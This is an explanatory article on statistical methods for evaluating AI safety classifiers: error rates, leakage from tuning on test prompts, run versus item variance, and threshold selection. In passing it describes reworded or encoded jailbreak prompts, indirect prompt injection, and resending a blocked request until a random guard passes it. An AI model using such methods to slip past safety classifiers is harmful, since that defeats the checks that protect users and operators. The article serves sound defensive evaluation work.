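# Held-out prompts and split-half transfer tests in evaluations of safety classifiers

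## What is measured when a safety classifier is tested

A safety classifier, often called a guard, is a model that labels a text as harmful or benign so that a system can block it or let it pass. Companies that run chatbots commonly use one to check each user's request, and the language model answers only if the request is labeled benign. Many classifiers also check the answer before the user sees it. To test a classifier, an evaluator runs it on requests with known labels and counts how many harmful requests it labels benign and how many benign requests it labels harmful. How well those counts predict its mistakes on new requests depends on what else the evaluator or the classifier's developer used the test requests for.

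### Inputs, outputs and the three common kinds

Llama Guard 3 is a typical guard. Meta made it by fine-tuning (training further on labelled examples) its eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, it still works by producing text. It takes an instruction that lists hazard categories, followed by a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists which of fourteen categories the text violates. These range from violent crimes to defamation.

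WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, instead gives three yes-or-no answers about one exchange: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the assistant's response is harmful. If there is no response yet, the response field stays empty and only the first answer matters. WildGuard is a seven-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral, fine-tuned on 86,759 examples (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*).

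A general-purpose language model can also serve as a safety classifier without fine-tuning, if the evaluator instructs it to judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared such instructed judges with fine-tuned classifiers on 300 prompts and responses. Most of the prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and the task was to recognise harmful compliance. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model given a custom instruction, missed 5.5% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the others. The original Llama Guard, a fine-tuned classifier, missed 60.9% and wrongly flagged 9.0%. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed only 10.9%, so the comparison does not show that instructed judges beat fine-tuned classifiers in general.

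Probes are a third kind. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that multiplies each number in one such list *h* by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant: score = *w* · *h* + *b*. Fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate harmful from benign examples. In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to find out whether a guard that lets an obfuscated harmful prompt through has still represented its content. They could read activations at 64 places in each guard, at two token positions in each of 32 layers.

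### From scores to rates

A classifier's "unsafe" label is based on a numerical score. Meta treats the probability of the first output token as the probability that the text is unsafe, and flags a prompt when that score is above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used the simplest default, flagging a prompt when the "unsafe" label scored higher than the "safe" one.

The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Zhang and colleagues ran both guards on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. They report the benign counts and the difference between the two rates, so the harmful counts can be calculated by addition.

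| Guard | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98 | 2 | 23 | 77 | 98% | 23% |
| WildGuard | 99 | 1 | 45 | 55 | 99% | 45% |

The guards differ by only one prompt in how many harmful prompts they detect, but WildGuard flags nearly twice as many harmless requests. A detection rate is nearly useless without the false-positive rate, because a classifier could detect every harmful prompt simply by flagging all prompts.

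Both rates depend on the test set as well as the guard. Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 5.7% in Meta's internal test on English prompts, about a quarter of the 23% in the table. The rate is probably higher on JailbreakBench partly because each benign request there shares its topic with a harmful one. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether a model should refuse them, so part of the 23% may reflect a difference in policy.

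Many papers report precision, the share of flags that are correct, or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Both depend on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 81% in the table (98 of 121 flags). With 10,000 benign prompts for every 100 harmful ones, and the same detection and false-positive rates, its precision would fall to 4%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one, computed as the share of all harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counted as half. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A threshold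 of 0.5 gives a detection rate of two thirds and a false-positive rate of one third. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the detection rate to 100% without adding false positives, but the AUROC does not change.

A classifier can score above the chance AUROC of 0.5 without having learned anything about harm. The harmful requests in JailbreakBench average 86.0 characters and the benign ones 73.8. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654.

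### Items, prompts, rewrites and runs

A test set modelled on JailbreakBench might pair 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics. In one JailbreakBench pair, the harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity that enriches its founder, and the benign one is for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. Matching the topics keeps a classifier from scoring well just by recognising subjects that sound dangerous. Testers usually include reworded requests as well as plain ones, because people trying to get past a classifier reword their requests.

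Each request now appears in five forms, the plain text and four rewrites. A rewrite changes the form of a request, for example by paraphrasing it, framing it as role-play or encoding its letters. An item is one request together with all its forms, and a prompt is one of those forms, given to the classifier as a single text. The test set therefore has 200 items and 1,000 prompts, 500 of them harmful and 500 benign. A run is one pass of the classifier over a fixed set of prompts, here all 1,000.

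The detection rate is now calculated over 500 prompts, but these are only 100 harmful requests, each written in five forms. A classifier that misses all five forms of the fake charity request loses a full percentage point for what is arguably one gap. It may likewise gain a point if it has learned to flag that particular request, perhaps because the request was among its training examples.

### Where tuning enters

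For testing purposes, tuning is any choice that someone makes after seeing scores, which covers much more than training. A developer or evaluator can choose the training data, the fit of a probe, the layer the probe reads, the threshold, the wording of the instruction, the rules for turning outputs and annotations into labels, and the model itself.

Developers sometimes adjust training data after seeing a classifier's errors. While developing the safety classifier WildGuard, Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on an early version of their data, looked at the responses it mislabelled, and had GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, write more examples of the same types. Many of the errors were on responses to queries in the style of XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. XSTest also supplied the prompts for one of the two benchmarks they later used to measure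 how well WildGuard recognises refusals. They also tried several learning rates and kept the best.

With a probe, someone also has to fit the weights on labelled prompts and choose the layer and token position. An evaluator who tries all 64 positions and publishes the highest AUROC has used the scores to choose the position, even if no single fit looks suspicious. The threshold may also come from scores. In their probe readings, Zhang and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of the benign scores and report how the counts change at other settings.

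The wording of the instruction matters for any classifier that takes one. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) designed the first version of *Llama Guard* so that users could replace its hazard policy with their own, by naming other categories or adding two to four examples for each. Meta's documentation of the *Llama Guard 3* prompt format still allows this. An evaluator who tries five descriptions of "privacy" and keeps the best has tuned the classifier, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Rao and colleagues similarly tried several instructions for GPT-4, their main point of comparison, including some with extra guidelines or a request for step-by-step reasoning, and used the one that performed best overall across the evaluations. That choice favours GPT-4 over their own guard, so tuning on test prompts doesn't always favour the system that a paper presents.

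Label rules can change a result more than any of the other choices. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guards on 79,331 samples. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. Counting "controversial" as unsafe rather than safe raises its detection rate from 46.75% to 83.97% and moves it from tenth place to first, but lowers its precision from 89% to 69%. Harsh and colleagues' reason for counting it as unsafe is that the label covers content harmful in context, but Qwen Guard's first place depends on that rule.

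The "true" labels that a classifier's outputs are compared with also depend on a choice. Most samples in the paper have a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the evaluators have to choose the score at which "unsafe" begins. Raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Qwen Guard's measured detection rate from 71% to 92%, even though its outputs stay the same. The evaluators defend their threshold of 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own figures it peaks at 0.4 for all five leading guards.

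Choosing the top guard from a benchmark ranking is also a form of tuning, so a team that does this should expect a somewhat lower score on its own traffic. The size of the drop depends on how close the candidates' scores are and how many prompts were used to compare them. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, Llama-3-70B agreed with the human labels in 90.7% of 300 cases and GPT-4 in 90.3%, a difference of one case. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on six different base models, and F1 for harmful prompts on their own test set stayed between 88.2 and 89.5, so picking among those six could not have inflated that figure by much.

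### Two routes of leakage

These choices do no harm if the published figure comes from other items. The tuning set contains the items used to make the choices, and the report set contains the separate items used to calculate the published figure. Item leakage occurs when the classifier, or the person tuning it, gets information about an item in the report set from that item or a near copy.

Leakage on the evaluator's side happens during the test. An evaluator might lower the threshold until the classifier flags 475 of the 500 harmful prompts, then report a detection rate of 95%. Or they might fit a probe on the 200 plain requests and score it on the 800 rewrites. Although none of the rewrites were in the fitting data, the plain version of each one was, so the probe can do well by recognising requests it was fitted on. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect and found it to be large for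 some obfuscated prompts.

A leak on the developer's side happens before the test, when the developer trains the classifier, knowingly or not, on requests that later appear in the benchmark. Public benchmarks make this easy. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 45 came from earlier published collections, and Chao and colleagues offer their archive of jailbreak prompts as a starting set for training models to resist attacks. Outsiders can search WildGuard's training data for such overlap because Rao and colleagues released it. They can search little of Llama Guard 3's, because its model card names one public source of prompts and describes the rest as additional human and synthetic data.

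A published guard that an evaluator runs once, with its default instruction and threshold, is exposed only to leakage on the developer's side, because the evaluator has chosen nothing by score. The two guards in the table above come close to this case. Zhang and colleagues did make one correction after seeing a result, because they had first read a guard's verdict at the wrong position in the output and got a flag rate of zero. They now check the position by testing whether the two label words hold nearly all the probability there, which doesn't use information about which prompts are harmful. A probe fitted to the same guard's activations on the same 200 requests is exposed to leakage from both the developer's side and the evaluator's.

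An evaluator can deal with their own leakage by splitting the 200 requests, making every choice on one part and reporting results on the other. Splitting doesn't address the developer's leakage, because a developer who trained on all 200 requests trained on both parts.

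## Why repeated runs on the same prompts do not replace new prompts

Averaging repeated runs on the same prompts gives a better estimate of how often the classifier flags those prompts, but it hardly improves the estimate of how often the classifier flags harmful requests in general. An evaluator may avoid splitting the prompts, since that leaves fewer for both tuning and reporting, and instead tune on one run of the full set and publish the average of ten more. That average keeps most of the advantage that tuning gained on these prompts.

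### Item variance and run variance

Some classifiers can give different verdicts on the same prompt. An instructed language model does so when it picks its answer at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Let p_i be the chance that such a classifier flags item i in any one run, and suppose for now that each item has only one written form. An evaluator draws n harmful items at random from a large population of requests, runs the classifier R times over them, and calculates the share of all nR verdicts that are flags. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times with newly drawn items, the variance of this detection rate would be

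Var(detection rate) = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nR)

where E stands for the average over the population.

Var(p_i), the item variance, measures how much requests differ in their chance of being flagged. It is zero if the classifier flags every request with the same probability, and largest if it always flags some requests and never flags others. p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of a single verdict on request i. It is zero when the verdict never changes and 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely, and its average over all requests is the run variance. Averaging R independent verdicts on each request divides the run variance by R but leaves the item variance unchanged, because every run uses the same requests with the same p_i.

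A classifier might have a mean detection rate of 0.80, an item variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.04. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two variances add up to the mean times one minus the mean, which is 0.16 here. The standard error is the square root of the measured rate's variance, and is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

| Harmful requests | Runs | Classifier calls | Standard error, in percentage points |
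|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.46 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

Running the same prompts nine more times lowers the standard error by half a point, and no number of repeated runs can bring it below 3.46 points. Adding 300 new prompts instead halves the standard error.

For many guards, the variance between runs is zero. Zhang and colleagues ran the guards without random sampling, so a second run would return the same verdicts. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate on JailbreakBench's 100 benign requests would still be 23% after a thousand runs. As an estimate of the rate on benign requests of that kind, the 23% would still have a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval from about 15% to 31%.

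Making a random classifier deterministic does not remove the uncertainty either. Every p_i becomes 0 or 1, and if the mean stays at 0.80, the item variance rises from 0.12 to 0.16. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to get steadier scores. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, and setting the temperature to zero triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. When a model answers in one token, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the answer token instead. For a guard that samples "safe" or "unsafe", recording the probability of "unsafe" in a single pass gives the same average as unlimited runs, with the standard error of 3.46 points.

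### How large the two variances are in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured proportions close to those in the example for language models that write code. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, and an automatic judge accepted or rejected each program. Item variance made up 74% of the total for the median model, compared with 75% in the example. Unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and warn that run variance could be larger at higher temperatures.

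A study of refusals is closer to the case of safety classifiers. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) extended JailbreakBench to 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and divided them into three sets of 100 pairs. They ran Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, ten times on each set, and had another model judge whether each response was a refusal. Gemma wrongly refused 19.6% of the harmless requests in the test set, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. These two figures imply a run variance of about 0.04 and an item variance of about 0.12, almost exactly as in the example. The same calculation on the other two sets gives item variances of 0.12 and 0.07, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of how the variance divides between runs and items.

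Dherin and colleagues report a 95% interval of 18.2% to 21.0% for the test set, which they say covers random variation in Gemma's output but not the choice of prompts. An interval that covered both would run from about 12.7% to 26.5%. To support generalisation to unseen prompts, they rely on having kept the test set separate from the sets they used for tuning. That separation removes the advantage gained by tuning, but not the sampling error from using 100 test prompts.

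When Dherin and colleagues divided the 300 pairs into three sets at random, wrongful refusals differed by up to 8.0 points between sets, and compliance with harmful requests by up to 5.2. They then measured how Gemma handled each pair and swapped pairs between sets until the averages nearly matched. The final rates of wrongful refusal were 18.0%, 18.8% and 19.6%, but because the sets were built to agree, their closeness is not evidence that the choice of prompts hardly matters. With an item variance of 0.12, two random sets of 100 prompts would typically differ by about 5 points.

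Some published variance shares look much smaller because they measure something else. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes 1.2% of the variance to pure repeat effects in a comparison of reasoning strategies and 0.6% in a comparison of models. These effects seem to be shifts in the score of a whole run. Changes in the answer to a single item between runs would mostly fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

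Repeated runs can help much more when an evaluator compares two systems on the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other on each item cancels much of the item variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the item variance left after this subtraction is usually smaller than the run variance. Reruns could therefore make a comparison between two instructions more precise for a judge that samples its verdicts. They add nothing for deterministic guards, whose results still depend on which items happened to be chosen. In Wang's example, two models answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. This two-question lead is well within chance, even if neither model ever changes an answer.

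### The same mistake in psychology

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of treating a result found on one sample of words as true of language in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies Clark's argument to claims about GPT-4's abilities, retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, times a group of people on them, and finds that people take significantly longer over the nouns. Another experimenter picks different nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. The two findings can't both hold for nouns and verbs in general, though each may be correct for the words tested.

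Each experimenter treated the words as fixed, although the words were a sample, just as the participants were. Recruiting more participants would have made each result more significant without resolving the contradiction, because the new participants would have seen the same words. In a classifier test, prompts correspond to the words and runs to the participants. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments that sample both words and participants. They found that tests that account for only one of the two samples can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, which would raise an intended rate of 5% to at least 50%.

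### Rewrites of the same request

Rewrites add prompts without adding requests, so they bring back the problem in a milder form. Suppose each request appears in m forms, and let r be the correlation between the classifier's verdicts on two forms of the same request. The variance of the detection rate is then larger than it would be for the same number of unrelated prompts by a factor called the design effect:

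design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Each form gives as much information as a new request if r is 0, but all the forms together give only as much as one request if r is 1.

The test set described earlier has 500 harmful prompts, made from 100 requests in five forms each. At a detection rate of 0.80, an evaluator who treated the prompts as unrelated would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points. If r is 0.6, the design effect is 3.4 and the correct standard error is 3.3 points, so the 500 prompts give about the same precision as 147 unrelated ones.

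When a prompt is run repeatedly, all its forms are identical. In the earlier example, r would be 0.75, so ten runs per prompt would have a design effect of 7.75. An evaluator who counted 1,000 verdicts as 1,000 prompts would report a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling their own data this way made intervals about half as wide as they should be, even with only five runs.

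An evaluator does not need to know r in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped observations. For every ordered pair of different prompts from the same request, the evaluator multiplies the two prompts' deviations from the overall mean. The evaluator then sums these products, divides by the square of the number of prompts, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error to get the squared clustered standard error. The products are positive when the classifier catches both forms or misses both, which increases the standard error. If every request has the same number of forms, averaging the verdicts within each request and computing an ordinary standard error over the 100 averages gives practically the same answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends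 clustering, with a small-sample correction that matters most when there are few groups.

MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, is the closest to a set of rewrites among the benchmarks Miller analysed. Clustering by problem raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to an r of about 0.28. With that r, the standard error for the 500 harmful prompts would be 2.6 points. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, the clustered standard errors were 1.10 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. Because the effect varies this much, an evaluator should measure it on their own test set rather than use a figure from another benchmark.

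Clustering by request doesn't account for the choice of rewrites. All 100 requests appear in the same four rewrites, and another evaluator might have chosen four others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats items, wordings and repetitions as three separate samples. Adding requests reduces the error from the choice of requests, but provides no information about kinds of rewrites that the test doesn't contain.

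### Why a held-out run keeps the advantage from tuning

Suppose an evaluator tries several instructions on 100 harmful prompts, keeps the best instruction, runs the classifier again on the same prompts and reports only the new run. The evaluator did not use that run's verdicts for tuning, but had already used all 100 prompts to choose the instruction.

Suppose the chosen instruction flagged 84% of the harmful requests in the tuning run but would flag 80% of harmful requests in general. With an item variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.04, on average three of the four extra percentage points come from requests that happen to suit this instruction, and one comes from chance in the verdicts. A new run on the same requests removes only the point due to chance, so it gives 83% on average, while new requests would give 80%. If the classifier is deterministic, a new run repeats the same verdicts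 and gives 84% again.

Further runs make the report more misleading because they narrow the interval around the wrong number. Ten new runs would also average 83%, and an interval based only on the variation between them would extend from roughly 82% to 84% and exclude the true rate. Changing the random seed does not fix this. Rerunning a probe does not help either. The probe may have gained far more than four points by fitting its weights to individual requests, and once fitted, it gives each of those requests the same score in every run if the activations it reads are the same.

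### What repeated runs can measure

Reruns do show how stable a classifier's verdicts are. Two runs give a first estimate of the run variance, which is half the share of prompts on which they disagree. A run variance of 0.04 means that 8% of verdicts change from one run to the next. This matters for security because a user can resend a blocked request. If a classifier flags a request with probability 0.8 each time, independently of earlier verdicts, a user who sends it five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once.

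An evaluator who runs each prompt only once cannot separate unstable verdicts from other sources of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording changes benchmark scores, used one run per wording, so its estimate of the effect of wording includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit. Dherin and colleagues used a model to label Gemma's responses as refusals or answers. They ran this judge five times on each response at temperature zero, and all five labels matched in 99.79% of cases. The judge is therefore very consistent, but it could still give the same wrong label each time.

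Reruns are also enough when the evaluation is only about the prompts being tested. For example, a company may want to know only how reliably its classifier blocks a list of known attacks that it must block. Item variance then does not contribute to the error, and each additional run reduces the error that remains.

Repeating some prompts can save money even when the aim is to measure performance on new requests, because someone has to write and label each new prompt. Zhou and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs per prompt as √[(run variance ÷ item variance) × (cost of a new prompt ÷ cost of one call)]. If a new prompt costs as much as 100 calls, the variances in the example give about six runs per prompt. A deterministic guard needs only one run per prompt, whatever a new prompt costs.

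## How choosing thresholds and instructions on the test prompts raises the score

If an evaluator tries several versions of a classifier on the same prompts and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high. This happens even if nobody trains anything and all the versions are equally good. The size of the excess depends on the number of versions, the number of prompts, and how often the versions make the same mistakes.

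### The best of twenty equal configurations

Suppose a guard has 20 configurations, which differ in threshold, instruction or layer, and each would flag exactly 80% of all harmful requests. An evaluator scores all 20 on the same 100 harmful requests, each in one written form, and every verdict is deterministic. Each measured detection rate then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4.0 percentage points. By luck, some configurations will score about 76% and others about 84%, and the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring one.

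If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. With a standard error of 4.0 points, that is 1.87 × 4.0 = 7.5 points, so the highest score averages about 87.5% when the true rate is 80%.

Independent errors are unrealistic, because all 20 configurations face the same requests and tend to miss the same difficult ones. Suppose instead that the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of 0.8. The error of configuration j, in percentage points, then has a part that all 20 share and a part of its own:

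error of j = 4.0 × (√0.8 · Z + √0.2 · E_j)

Z and the E_j are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z shifts all 20 scores equally, so it doesn't affect which configuration scores highest, and it averages to zero over many test sets. Only the E_j terms, which have a standard deviation of 4.0 × √0.2 = 1.79 points, inflate the highest score on average. The largest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so the highest score is on average 1.87 × 1.79 = 3.3 points too high, at about 83.3%.

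An evaluator can estimate the correlation by counting how often two configurations disagree. Two configurations that each flag 80% of requests disagree on 32% of them if their errors are independent, and on 6.4% if the correlation is 0.8. So the excess is still 3.3 points even when any two configurations agree on about 94 of the 100 requests.

If the evaluator runs the winner on 100 new requests, its expected score is 80%, because the choice depended only on the old requests and every configuration has the same probability of flagging a new one. The new score has a standard error of 4.0 points, so a single check could easily come out at 77% or 84%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

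Choosing a configuration on the test prompts also makes its false positive rate look lower than it is. If 20 configurations each have a true false positive rate of 20% and their errors are independent, the one that does best on 100 benign requests will appear to have a rate of about 12.5%.

When the configurations' true detection rates differ, choosing the highest-scoring one helps, but the reported figure is still too high. Suppose the true rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 4 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of 5 points, since 3² + 4² = 5², and the highest-scoring configuration measures about 89.3% on average. On average, 9/25 of its lead over 80% is real, so its true rate is about 83.4%, six points below the reported figure.

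The excess grows slowly as the evaluator tries more configurations. It averages 1.16 standard errors for 5 independent configurations, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. These figures apply when the evaluator chose all the configurations before seeing any verdicts. An evaluator who reads the missed requests and rewrites the instruction to catch them can raise the score much more, because each rewrite is tailored to particular requests in the test.

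Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) called this kind of error circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Brain-imaging researchers make it when they pick the locations that respond most strongly to a stimulus and then report the strength of the response from the same scans. Cawley and Talbot (2010) described the machine-learning version in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* and found that the resulting bias is often as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms.

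### Thresholds that just meet a target

A threshold is a single number, so tuning it usually inflates the score less than a long search over instructions does. The more common problem is that the classifier falls short of its target detection rate on new requests. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect at least 95% of harmful requests and tunes the threshold on half of JailbreakBench, a half that contains 50 harmful requests. The highest threshold that meets the target flags 48 of them, or 96%, and lies just under the third-lowest score. The 50 scores leave 51 gaps, counting those below the lowest and above the highest, and a new harmful request is equally likely to score in any of them. Three of the gaps lie below the third-lowest score, so the classifier will miss 3/51 of new harmful requests on average and detect 94.1%. In 54% of such samples, the true detection rate is below 95%.

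*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) measured how often thresholds miss their accuracy target on new data, in a task unrelated to safety. The models picked the intent of an utterance addressed to a virtual assistant, such as a question about the weather, from five options. They were Jev, which is available only through its vendor's API, and versions of the open model Laya. In Brom's setup, a model answers alone when the probability it gives its top option reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the utterance to a person. The target was 95% accuracy on the answers the model gives alone.

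Brom divided 2,000 utterances into random halves 1,000 times. Each time, Brom used a simple rule to choose the lowest threshold with a measured accuracy of at least 95% on the first half, then computed the accuracy on the second half. For seven of the ten combinations of model and language, accuracy on the second half was below 95% in 48% to 55% of the splits. For the other three, it was never below 95%, because those models got more than 95% of all utterances right and hardly needed a threshold. When the target was 99%, accuracy on the second half was below the target in 46% to 64% of the splits for all ten combinations.

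These rates are close to one half because the rule stops as soon as the measured accuracy reaches the target. The true accuracy at that threshold is usually close to 95%, and the accuracy measured on new data can fall above or below it. Brom treats this as an example of the selection bias that Cawley and Talbot described.

Learn then Test, a procedure from Angelopoulos and colleagues, includes a safety margin. It starts at the highest threshold, where the model answers only the utterances it is most confident about, and works downwards. At each threshold, it counts the answers and the correct answers, then calculates the probability that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get at least that many right. If this probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the procedure tries the next one down. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Because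 it stops there, testing many thresholds doesn't give it extra chances to pass a bad one. If new data resemble the calibration data, the chosen threshold has at least a 95% chance of meeting the 95% accuracy target.

When a threshold leaves the model with 500 answers, the simple rule allows 25 errors, but Learn then Test allows only 16. A threshold that leaves fewer than 59 answers can't pass Learn then Test even if every answer is right, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 58 out of 58 right slightly more than 5% of the time. The table shows Brom's results for the seven combinations in which the simple rule often fell short.

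| Model, language of the text | Simple rule: splits below 95% | Simple rule: answered alone, per 1,000 | Learn then Test: splits below 95% | Learn then Test: answered alone, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 50% | 995 | 10% | 976 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English | 48% | 868 | 11% | 829 |
| Laya English, English | 50% | 835 | 5% | 402 |
| Laya multilingual, English | 51% | 639 | 9% | 472 |
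| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 55% | 443 | 7% | 212 |
| Laya typed-decisions, Portuguese | 52% | 397 | 5% | 226 |
| Laya English, Portuguese | 52% | 327 | 2% | 89 |

The correction barely reduces the number of answers from Jev, but it halves the number from Laya English on English text. At a target of 99%, Learn then Test produced no usable threshold in any split for the three Laya versions that Brom had not fine-tuned on Portuguese text, so those models would have passed every Portuguese utterance to a person.

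Some of the Learn then Test rates are above 5% because the second half is a sample, so accuracy there can fall short by chance even when the threshold is sound. Brom's main test scored each threshold on all 2,000 utterances, and Learn then Test fell short for at most 3.2% of the calibration samples. That test draws its calibration samples from the same 2,000 utterances, so Brom also tried the thresholds on about 3,000 further utterances in each language. One fine-tuned model's overall accuracy was 97.5% on the old utterances and 96.5% on the new ones, and that one-point drop was enough to break the guarantee, with Learn then Test missing the 99% target for 30% of the calibration samples.

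An evaluator could apply the same test to a guard's detection rate. The margin would then lower the threshold, which would cause more false positives instead of more utterances passed to a person. But the 50 harmful requests in half of JailbreakBench are too few for a 95% target. A guard with a true detection rate of 95% has a 7.7% chance of flagging all 50, so even a perfect score would not pass. For a 90% target, the guard would have to flag at least 49.

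Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, instructed seven general models that accept images to label each input as safe or unsafe. They chose thresholds on the 8,109 training samples of UnsafeBench, a set of images, to detect as many unsafe inputs as possible while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. Depending on how they computed the score, the average false-positive rate was 5.4% to 6.0% on UnsafeBench's separate test samples and 16.2% to 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with written queries.

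Sampling error explains very little of the excess on HoliSafe-Bench. About 4,800 of the training samples were safe, so a false-positive rate of 5% would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. The two benchmarks contain different material, and more samples from UnsafeBench would not change that. The authors also tried to turn the scores into more accurate probabilities, but this did not help, and the average false-positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench were then 17.4% and 19.5%.

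One score in this experiment used the instruction, out of 15, that best met the target on the training samples. Its false-positive rate on UnsafeBench's test samples was 5.9%, compared with 6.0% for a score that averaged all 15 instructions. With thousands of samples, choosing the best of 15 instructions did not visibly increase the error.

### Instructions that suit the test

The wording of an instruction can change a classifier's rates far more than chance would. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared four instructions for Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, using 10,054 prompts from three benign datasets and three datasets of indirect prompt injections. Indirect prompt injections are commands that an attacker hides in material an AI system reads while working, such as an email or a tool's output.

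| Instruction | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the judge the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

An evaluator who looked only at the detection rate would choose the security analyst instruction, but with it the judge also flagged 40.6% of the prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary tasks, and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one of the injection datasets. Fomin considers that instruction unusable and treats the one with three examples as the strongest practical choice. Fomin also tried a fifth instruction, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, but left it out because the judge's answers to attacks broke off before the verdict.

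With this many prompts, the large gaps between the instructions are not luck, and new prompts from the same six datasets would probably show them again. The table does not show how much each gain depends on the kind of attack in the test. The second instruction names the attack to look for, which more than doubles detection and lowers false positives. This helps a system that only has to catch indirect injections, but it may do nothing against role-play jailbreaks. An evaluator needs other datasets to find out, and results on those can differ considerably. In the same study, the AUROC of a probe fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on datasets left out of its training.

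Even instructions that ask for the same thing can produce different scores. Weng and colleagues worded their instruction in 15 ways without changing the task or the labels. For a single input, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, depending on the model and the benchmark. An evaluator who tries several wordings can therefore choose from a range of scores, and the best wording may score highest partly because it happens to suit the test prompts.

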